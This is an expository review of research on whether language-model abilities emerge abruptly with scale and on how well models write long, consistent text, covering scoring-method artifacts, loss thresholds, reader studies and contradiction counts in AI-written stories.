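On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Gopher and Chinchilla models scored about 25%, which is chance on a test with four options. The largest Gopher model scored 60.0% and the largest Chinchilla model 67.6%. A steady gain of 21 to 23 points for every tenfold increase in compute would produce these endpoints. Even smaller models in both families were also at chance, so the curve must bend upward somewhere. The data aren't enough to tell whether scores climbed steadily after that bend or jumped.

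A chart that puts GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM on one compute axis will show some effects of data and design as if they were effects of scale. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had fewer parameters and less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens may have helped. This objection applies less to the Word in Context result, because PaLM's score also jumped between its own 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions.

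Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 models on six easier benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. The fitted curves were continuous and often wavy, with no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Gains became unreliable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. This is good evidence against a universal critical size but weaker evidence against thresholds in individual model families, because averaging many sharp steps at different sizes also gives a smooth curve. GPT-3 and LaMDA, for example, reached their arithmetic thresholds at compute budgets that differed by a factor of five.

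### How exact match can produce a steep rise

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the steep rises came from the scoring method. In their argument, if the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the probability of the right token, p, rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability

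p × p × … × p = pᴸ.

If the scorer counts wrong tokens instead, the score is L × (1 − p) on average. The table shows both scores for a 100-token answer, and only exact match for a 5-token answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens | Wrong tokens per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

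Each row cuts the number of mistakes by the same factor of ten, but when the long answer is scored by exact match, the model goes from almost never right to right a third of the time, and then to nearly always right. Its success rate in the first row is about one in 38,000, so it would almost certainly score zero on a benchmark with a few hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the same formula without that assumption by defining q as the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were. The score on a task of r steps is then q^r, and its slope with respect to q is r × q^(r−1). With 100 steps and q at 0.99, the slope is 37, so raising q by a tenth of a percentage point adds nearly four points to the score. With q at 0.9, the same improvement adds almost nothing.

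### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers stayed flat at smaller model sizes and rose only at larger ones. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size.

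They also wrote many more test questions. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, so the apparent zeros had come partly from tests too short to detect rare successes. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts.

Berti and colleagues argue that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic, because answering 2,724 instead of 9,724 counts as one edit but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that the charts for the larger test set use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks mild. The objection to edit distance is fair if the aim is to measure useful arithmetic, but Schaeffer's aim was to find out whether the models were improving while still scoring zero, and they were. A more serious limit is that the two largest of the four models differ 26-fold in size, so the results can show improvement from each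 model to the next but can't establish that the curve is smooth between the last two.

The second test used BIG-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took a formula from the BIG-bench team that divides the total gain by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps),

with a minus sign if performance falls with scale. Of the 39 scoring rules that BIG-bench tasks preferred, at most five ever produced emergence by this measure. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, two rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent cases. One was exact match and the other was multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

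Berti and colleagues think the cut-off for this score was too strict. Schaeffer's team required a score above 100, so the total gain had to be more than a hundred times the typical step. A series of four models with benchmark results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The 92% figure also depends on how common the two rules are. If most tasks use one of them, most thresholds will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that chance alone could make a few of the curves behind the original claims look abrupt, because BIG-bench offers some 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, or close to 90,000 combinations.

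In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced "emergence" in image models where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the count rose sharply at a particular size. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when the researchers required several correct classifications in a row. These experiments establish that a scoring rule can create a steep rise on its own, but not that scoring created the rises in language models.

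Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they caution that nothing in their work should be read as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their experiments support this conclusion, but not Schaeffer's stronger statement, in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

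### How much of GPT-3's rise the formula explains

The formula can also be applied to the best-known example, three-digit addition, on which GPT-3's accuracy rose from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80.2% with 175 billion. Under pᴸ, the negative logarithm of the accuracy is L times the loss per token, and L cancels in the ratio between the two models. The formula therefore implies that the loss on the answer tokens fell by a factor of about 11 while the number of parameters rose by a factor of 13. Over the same range, Kaplan's power law for model size predicts a drop of only about 18% in the loss on ordinary text.

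Accuracy on the sums rose from 8% to 80% with 13 times the parameters. Chinchilla's refitted formula has an exponent of 0.35 for the part of the loss due to limited model size. If the loss on sums had followed that exponent, the same improvement would have taken about 1,100 times the parameters. If each answer had three equally hard tokens, the chance of getting each token right would also have risen steeply, from about 0.43 to about 0.93.

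If the loss on the answer follows a power law, a longer answer moves the exact-match curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. At any answer length, going from 10% to 90% requires the loss on the answer to fall by a factor of about 22, so how abrupt the rise looks depends on how quickly that loss falls with scale. The slides for the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), from a seminar at Stanford, show a nearly vertical rise by using an exponent of 10, about thirty times Chinchilla's.

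Exact-match scoring explains why small models appeared unable to do arithmetic and why the improvement became visible so late, but not why GPT-3 improved so much faster at arithmetic than at predicting text. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the Stanford work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Thresholds on multiple-choice tests

The formula doesn't obviously apply to tests where the answer is a single letter, since errors can't accumulate over one token. Wei and colleagues had already made this point in 2022, calling the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" because scores also rose abruptly past a certain scale on MMLU, Word in Context and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

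Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading is also discontinuous. A model might raise its probability for the right option from 0.1 to 0.3 and get no credit, because another option still has 0.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this point. Let Z be a continuous measure of how well a model handles a question, and let the benchmark report the share of questions on which Z exceeds a threshold. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small increase in Z can take most of them over the threshold at once. A mixture of easy and hard questions can also hide gradual progress. Berti and colleagues describe work in which scores at some levels of difficulty first fell and then rose with scale, while scores at others first rose and then fell, so the average stayed flat.

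Still, multiple-choice grading should conceal less than exact match does. A model that even slightly favours right answers will usually choose them a little more than a quarter of the time, and a test with thousands of questions can detect this. But if a model has a strong bias, such as nearly always choosing the first option, a slight preference for right answers will never change its choice. To rule this out, researchers have to look at the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

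Wei and colleagues examined the loss on the right answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA had shown a threshold. In all six, the loss had been falling while the ordinary score was still at chance, which supports Schaeffer's account. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of the wrong answers had been rising too, because the larger models were giving fewer extreme probabilities. The log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers separated only at a certain scale, which was also where the score rose. Some of the smooth improvement in loss therefore did not reflect improvement at the task.

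They also rescored three tasks with written answers using measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the thresholds remained. BLEU and ROUGE count words and phrases shared with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues later found in simulations that BLEU and one version of ROUGE fall sharply when the error rate per token rises a little, so this check is less independent than it seemed.

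### Plotting scores against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of continuous scoring in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with the same data, tokenization and architecture, so differences between model families could not confuse the results. Three large models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. This produced dozens of closely spaced data points, compared with two or three in the 2022 survey.

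"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (Du et al., 2024) plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes then fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss. The scores did not fall on a single curve when plotted against training compute.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all the models scored about as well as guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written answers, and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues suspect that scores on these four improved later because the questions are harder. The format does not explain the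 difference, because scores on a reading comprehension test with the same format as MMLU improved from the start.

They then rescored the two exams using the average probability that the model gave to the right option. This measure is continuous, so it would reveal even a slight lean towards right answers. It stayed at chance level when the loss was above 2.2 and rose as the loss fell below that. Multiple-choice grading therefore did not cause the threshold on these exams.

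This result conflicts with a finding by Schaeffer and colleagues. On BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA had a threshold under multiple-choice grading, they found smooth improvement using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Du and colleagues explain why the Brier score can mislead. Suppose a four-option test has each letter as the right answer equally often. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives every option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better, though neither has used the questions. A model's score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 entirely because it stops always choosing the first option and spreads its probability evenly.

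Du and colleagues calculated what a model that knows nothing would score by guessing on the four tasks in Schaeffer's chart, assuming that Schaeffer's team had divided each score by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If the assumption is right, the smooth Brier curves still contain a threshold. More generally, changing to a continuous score settles little unless the chart also shows the score of a model that knows nothing.

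Du and colleagues found a bend rather than a jump, though, and they write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is low enough. They formalise this with a function that is zero above a threshold loss and rises as the loss falls below it. Since loss falls smoothly with model size when the amount of data is fixed, the same function predicts a threshold in size, which would account for the cases in the 2022 survey.

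The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training data and tokenizer. They could not check the thresholds on two public model families, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on the relevant tests and the LLaMA developers had not released intermediate checkpoints. Berti and colleagues note that the models cover only about two orders of magnitude in size. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues, in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after the type of training text changed. Loss seems to be a good guide to ability only among models trained with the same recipe.

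### When only a complete answer counts

Exact match may be the right metric even where it creates the steepness. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. For someone who needs a correct 100-token program, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 turns a useless tool into one that works about a third of the time. Counting wrong tokens would show smoother progress, but it would be a less accurate measure of how useful the tool is.

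The ReFORM Reading Group similarly argues that many of the capabilities people care about may not be smooth functions of the probability of each token. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best scoring rule depends on human preferences, and knew of no work on whether human judgement also has thresholds. A developer forecasting the next model's performance should track the continuous score, because it changes before the exact score does, but needs the exact score to decide what the model will be used for or to judge what harm it could do.

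### How much depends on the prompt

The scale at which an ability appears depends on both the model and how it is prompted. In experiments summarised by Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, and separated the effect of worked examples in the prompt from the effect of training on instructions. Without worked examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing and had no emergent abilities, except on two tasks. One tests knowledge of Hinduism, which is mostly memory, and the other tests the grammar of nonsense words.

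Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed new abilities were mostly one ability, in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. On this view, a larger model gets better at using examples, which raises its scores on many benchmarks at once. It does not separately acquire analogies, proverbs and logic puzzles at a critical size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the improvement in using examples as predictable. This is consistent with GPT-3's average gain from worked examples, which grew steadily with size.

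The finding leaves fewer things to explain, but it does not change the thresholds. GPT-3's performance on addition still rose suddenly with scale when it was given worked examples. The finding also concerns models from before 2024, and Berti and colleagues question whether it still applies, because newer models do well on much harder tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K, one of the four benchmarks on which all of Du's models had started at zero or chance.

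### Objections to the word "emergence"

Several critics argued in 2025 that both sides had been using the wrong concept of emergence. In physics and biology, a system has emergent properties when a short description of the whole predicts its behaviour without reference to its parts, regardless of how quickly or surprisingly those properties appear. Engineers, for example, can describe the flow of water by its pressure and total mass without tracking the molecules. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a language model should qualify as having emergent properties only if researchers can find such a simplified mechanism inside the network and show that it accounts for the ability in question.

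By that standard, no benchmark curve, whatever its shape, is enough to show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program whose performance jumps when a programmer adds the last piece it needs to work. Nobody would call the result emergent. They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions such as freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters and a huge body of human writing. Much of a model's ability may simply have come from that writing.

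Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that Wei's 2022 definition deals only with appearances, but thinks the emergence is real. He argues that if developers had only ever built very large models, nobody could say that smaller models lacked an ability, so nothing would be emergent by that definition, although the models would be the same. He thinks the abilities emerge from the interaction of many simple units during training, and that scale is only one of the conditions. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for this account incomplete. Berti and colleagues agree with the demand for mechanisms, and note that researchers have not yet looked for one behind most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

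These critics are right that the word has come to mean "sudden", "unexpected" and "not deliberately trained" in different papers. But their proposal doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether a model ten times larger will be able to write working malware. That developer needs to know the shape of the curve and whether anyone can predict it. An ability could still appear without warning even if it has no tidy mechanism behind it.

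### Which kind of jump survives

The benchmark evidence best supports calling these rises jumps in the sense that they were surprising. Nobody could have predicted GPT-3's addition score from the near-zero scores of its smaller versions, and the GPT-3 team drew the wrong lesson from the model's failure on Word in Context. The loss on the correct answers gives some warning that a score may soon change, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the scale at which the rise would come. Later forecasting methods address this problem. Failure at one scale also has not reliably predicted failure at the next. The 45 BIG-bench tasks on which no model beat chance in 2022 included program synthesis and a Python programming challenge, but by 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.7% on a test of code generation.

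Benchmark scores can rise sharply with scale, but in a weaker sense than the 2022 survey suggested. Success on a long answer can go from rare to normal over a narrow range of scale, and the MMLU curve still bends after researchers remove the effect of the scoring rule. Neither is a discontinuity in what the model has learned. Du's curves have a corner and then a slope, and the GPT-3 curve has no points in the range where a discontinuity would have to be. Each point on these curves also usually comes from a single training run, so the random seed could make a rise look sharper or smoother than it is.

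Much of the apparent suddenness in the original charts came from large gaps in compute between models. Where one model had 43 or 66 times the compute of the next one down, as with Gopher and Chinchilla, almost any improvement would have looked sudden. None of these curves plots performance against time, so they can't show whether progress sped up.

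## Long-form text as judged by readers and tests

Stories and reports have no right answer that a program could check, as sums and multiple-choice exams do. To find out whether scaling gave models the ability to write at length, researchers have had to rely on human readers and, more recently, on other language models as judges. Long-form text here means text of about a thousand words or more that has to stay consistent throughout. Most of the early evidence comes from shorter texts.

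### GPT-2's chosen samples

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with samples in which the model continued openings written by people. The company described the samples as close to human quality and coherent over a page or more.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that staff had picked the samples by hand. They thought the selection was fairly representative, but they needed a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half of the attempts were reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects, the model could do badly. It repeated itself, changed topic for no reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

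If half of a model's attempts are acceptable, the best of four will be acceptable 94% of the time. Hand-picked samples therefore show what a model can do in a good attempt, but someone who saw only those samples could not tell whether GPT-2 usually succeeded or did so half the time.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. OpenAI thought it produced coherent text more easily than the 117-million version but less easily than the full 1.5-billion model. The improvement across the three sizes was gradual, judging by the staff's impressions.

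### GPT-3's news articles

In a 2020 experiment, Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 models of eight sizes write articles for 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com. Each prompt included three real news articles as examples, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat a headline as a tweet and write replies to it. The generated articles averaged about 200 words, compared with 215 for the originals. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones.

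For each model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz in which they read either the human or the machine version of each article. They chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so guessing gives 50%. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers also tested deliberately bad articles, generated by a small model with no examples and more random word choice.

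| Model | Accuracy at spotting machine text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control, 160 million parameters | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Readers' accuracy fell as the models grew, but unevenly. They did worse on text from the 350-million-parameter model than on text from the 760-million one, and their accuracy hardly changed between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Between 13 and 175 billion, where GPT-3's addition score had risen steeply, readers' accuracy fell by only three percentage points, and the two intervals overlap. The drop was small partly because readers were already close to guessing.

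A follow-up used 12 longer world news stories from Reuters, averaging 569 words, and GPT-3 wrote versions averaging 498. Readers again spotted 88% of the deliberately bad articles but only 52% of GPT-3's.

Writing a news article that passes for human work is a limited achievement, because the reader can't check the facts. GPT-3 had no information about the events in the headlines and had to invent the details. Brown and colleagues list factual errors, repetition, non sequiturs and odd phrasing as signs that could reveal a machine-written article, but these were often too subtle for readers to notice. The most convincing article was about a split in the United Methodist Church. Readers who gave a definite answer about whether a human or a machine wrote it were right only 12% of the time.

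In a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues, special instructions and examples raised readers' accuracy at recognising machine text to only about 55%, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). The survey also notes that machine text is easier to recognise in longer passages.

Dou and colleagues (2022) asked readers to mark the errors in news paragraphs instead of guessing who wrote them, and collected about 41,000 marked passages. Larger models made fewer common-sense errors but did not improve at mathematics. The settings that control how the software picks each token also strongly affected how good the text seemed, so some of what readers noticed was unrelated to model size.

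### What a longer text demands

A language model has to stay on topic even in a 200-word article. In a 10,000-word story, it also has to keep the characters' names, ages and locations consistent, resolve what it sets up and maintain the same tone, while generating the text one token at a time.

The most basic requirement is access to the earlier text. A model can use only what fits in its context window, which for every GPT-3 model was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. A model with that limit has no access to the beginning of a 3,000-word story when it writes the end, however many parameters it has. Context windows have since grown. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, each long enough to hold nearly any one of their 6,000 novels together with a detailed plan.

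A model can contradict earlier text even when that text is still available to it. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then used another language model to find contradictions and quote both passages. In one example, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. Contradictions about facts and about the timeline were the most common.

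Contradictions about geography came, on average, 31% of the story's length after the original fact, and contradictions about dates 30% after it. Slips in the narrator's point of view came within 5%. This suggests that confused geography comes from failing to keep track of distant text, while slips in point of view are local mistakes. The next-token predictions of two Qwen models were also 12% and 19% more uncertain in the passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. A writing system could use this uncertainty to decide when to stop and check.

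Human readers are poor at finding these errors. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. The automated judge found only 550, and two professional web novelists found 171. The novelists earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so haste explains some of the difference. Even so, a story that satisfies its readers may contain many contradictions.

### Whether errors compound

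Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that models of this kind must fail at length. LeCun (2024) set out the argument on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

This is the exact-match formula with 1 − e in place of p. At an error rate of 1%, a 10,000-word story (about 14,300 tokens) would essentially never be correct. The slide describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

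The formula assumes that errors are independent and that none can be repaired. LeCun stated the independence assumption on a slide for a seminar at New York University, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats whether the assumptions hold as an empirical question.

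Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea that all tokens carry the same risk. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. These key tokens include names, factual claims and turns in an argument, while grammar and the neighbouring words largely settle the rest. If k is the number of key tokens, the formula becomes

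P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. With e_non close to zero, only k matters.

This alone does not refute LeCun's argument, because if k stays at 9% of the text, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore also hypothesize that k grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, because even a book draws on a limited set of facts. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their hypothesis also seems doubtful for fiction, where new characters, events and hints keep appearing and each new passage has to fit all the earlier ones.

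They argue more convincingly that not every mistake is final. Models often revise an earlier statement partway through an answer, and taking a majority vote over several attempts at a mathematics problem greatly improves accuracy.

Researchers can test whether errors compound by counting them in texts of different lengths. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) derives the two extremes. The total number of errors grows in proportion to length if earlier mistakes do not make later ones more likely, and as the square of the length in the worst case, where the error rate keeps rising.

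Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, although the relationship was much looser for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for DeepSeek-V3.2. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per word in 12,000-word stories than in 3,000-word ones.

A small, constant error rate would produce this proportional growth in contradictions, so LeCun's formula may fairly describe the chance that a story has none. GPT-5, the most consistent model in Li's comparison, had 0.113 detected contradictions per 10,000 words. If that rate held and errors struck at random, a 100,000-word novel would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. A novel with one contradiction is still readable, though, while one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. LeCun's conclusion would hold for stories only if one error led to more, and the measurements up to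 about 10,000 words give little sign of that.

### Stories of up to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the test to the length of a novel, but first had to change how they counted errors. When a judge read an entire long story, the errors it reported per word fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words and again between 50,000 and 100,000. This happened because the judge overlooked more errors, not because the writing improved. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge read the whole story but count only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words.

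They compared two ways of helping a model remember. In both, the model wrote one chapter at a time from the same fixed outline. In the first, it rewrote a running summary after each chapter. In the second, it kept a structured record of each character's current situation, past events and promises to the reader, such as a planted clue that the plot still had to use, and it could also search and correct earlier chapters. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

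| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

Errors do not compound enough to make the last chapters of a long novel many times worse than a short story. The largest increase in the table is 41%, for GPT-5.6 Luna with a summary, and most of it comes between 10,000 and 20,000 words. With the structured record, the error rate is 6% to 13% higher at 100,000 words than at 10,000.

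These systems do not write a novel in a single pass, so we can infer little from the results about how a model would perform alone. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the old worry that a model cannot roll back an early mistake. In a single pass, a model indeed cannot change the words it has already written, but the software around it can reopen an earlier chapter. When Wan and Chen removed the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier text, DeepSeek's rate at 20,000 words rose from 8.4 to 9.8. Removing the structured record instead raised it to 9.4.

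The number of contradictions found depends heavily on the judge. Li's judge found about 0.5 per 10,000 words in stories by DeepSeek-V3.2. Wan and Chen used a different judge and found about six per 10,000 words in stories that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in a single call, even on Li's measure, which counts each type of error once. The newer model is unlikely to be ten times worse, so neither figure is a reliable error rate for AI fiction, though comparisons within each study are still informative. By the stricter count, a 100,000-word novel from the better method would contain about 70 contradictions if the rest of the book resembled its final chapters.

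### Longer text without larger models

Coherent writing seems to depend on more than model size, although size appeared to explain it in the news-article experiment. In 2023, Eldan and Li introduced TinyStories, a data set of short stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories alone, wrote several fluent and consistent paragraphs. They were less than a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, whose articles readers had identified as machine-written 76% of the time.

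A small network can evidently produce coherent text if it doesn't also have to learn about subjects as varied as Brexit, chemistry and celebrity news. The size at which coherent text appears therefore depends on how varied the training text is. The small models still depended on larger ones, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote their training stories.

By 2024, models could read 100,000 tokens but struggled to write more than about 2,000 words. In *LongWriter* (2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues traced the limit to fine-tuning, the later training on example answers, because few of the examples were long. They assembled 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words by having a model plan each text and write it in sections. After training on these, a model with 9 billion parameters could write more than 10,000 words. This would have looked like a new ability to a user, though it required no additional scale.

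LongWriter-Zero, a successor, used reinforcement learning to increase how much a model can write in one go. In Li's comparison, its stories were the longest of any system, averaging 13,393 words, and had a middling rate of contradictions.

| System | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Average story length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
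| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 6,237 |
| Ring-1T | 0.54 | 5,264 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 5,424 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.67 | 13,393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.66 | 1,624 |

All the prompts asked for at least 8,000 words, and most models fell well short. GPT-4o never passed 3,000. Parameter count was a poor guide to consistency. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, was as consistent as Ring-1T, with a trillion, and slightly more consistent than Qwen3-235B. The two larger models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so total parameter counts somewhat exaggerate the small model's disadvantage. The models also differ in data and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that these other differences can outweigh a thirtyfold gap in parameters.

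In *POLARIS* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model with special training for long stories scored 52.1 for story quality, compared with 18.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of the same size, and 72.4 for GPT-5.4. Training closed about three fifths of the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4 with no extra parameters. However, GPT-5.4 was also the judge, and models tend to favour their own writing.

More elaborate methods do not always produce better stories. Wan and Chen tested DOME, which maintains a network of facts about the story and made about 3,500 calls to the model for a single 10,000-word story. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME produced 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when the model wrote the whole story in one call, and the prose was much worse. However, models writing in one call had trouble reaching the requested length. Only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts came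 within 20% of 10,000 words, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

A capable model is still necessary. *ConWriter* uses only strong models, on the grounds that very weak ones are unlikely to write a good long story. Wan and Chen's results suggest that a better model needs less help. At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well with an ordinary summary as with the structured record, while DeepSeek did much worse with the summary.

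Scale seems to have helped most with writing fluent, plausible passages on a wide range of subjects. Progress from a page to a novel has depended more on larger context windows, longer training examples and software that keeps notes. Nobody has trained a series of models closely spaced in size by the same recipe and evaluated their long stories, so there are no data to show whether this ability jumps at some scale.

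### What readers make of the prose

A consistent novel can still be dull. Wan and Chen's judge scored the stories written with the structured record between 9.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for writing quality at every length, but the judge was a language model from the same family as one of the models that wrote the stories. Human readers disagree with each other far more.

Blind comparisons with expert writers have used short passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the judgments of 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI models worked from a prompt with examples, the trained readers preferred the human passages for writing quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers preferred the AI passages by odds of 1.8 to one. The trained readers agreed with each other moderately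 well, but the general readers agreed hardly more than chance would produce, so the general readers' overall preference reflects little shared standard.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the books of particular authors, and readers preferred the results to the work of expert human writers. *Fabula* (2026) describes the same experiment as successfully imitating those authors' styles, as judged blind by readers with graduate-level training. Here too, changing the training data produced an improvement that might have been expected from a larger model.

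Ratings of AI writing depend partly on who is reading. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects earlier studies with conflicting results. Literary experts who compared AI with professional writers favoured the professionals, while ordinary readers sometimes preferred AI even to canonical poets. In the first part of *Bot or not*, a study from Villanova University, 1,498 adults each read one short story. The AI story got higher ratings for quality and absorption than the human one, but readers rated either story higher if they believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that the nearly 2,000 participants across the whole study could not tell the two apart.

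*Fabula* reviews research in which writers who have worked with these models complain of repetition, clichés, missing subtext and predictable or preachy endings. Zierstek and colleagues blame the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers reward an assistant for being honest, direct and clear, but fiction often needs narrators who mislead and characters who lie. A model trained this way explains its characters' motives too fully and settles their conflicts too soon. If this is right, more pretraining would not fix these problems.

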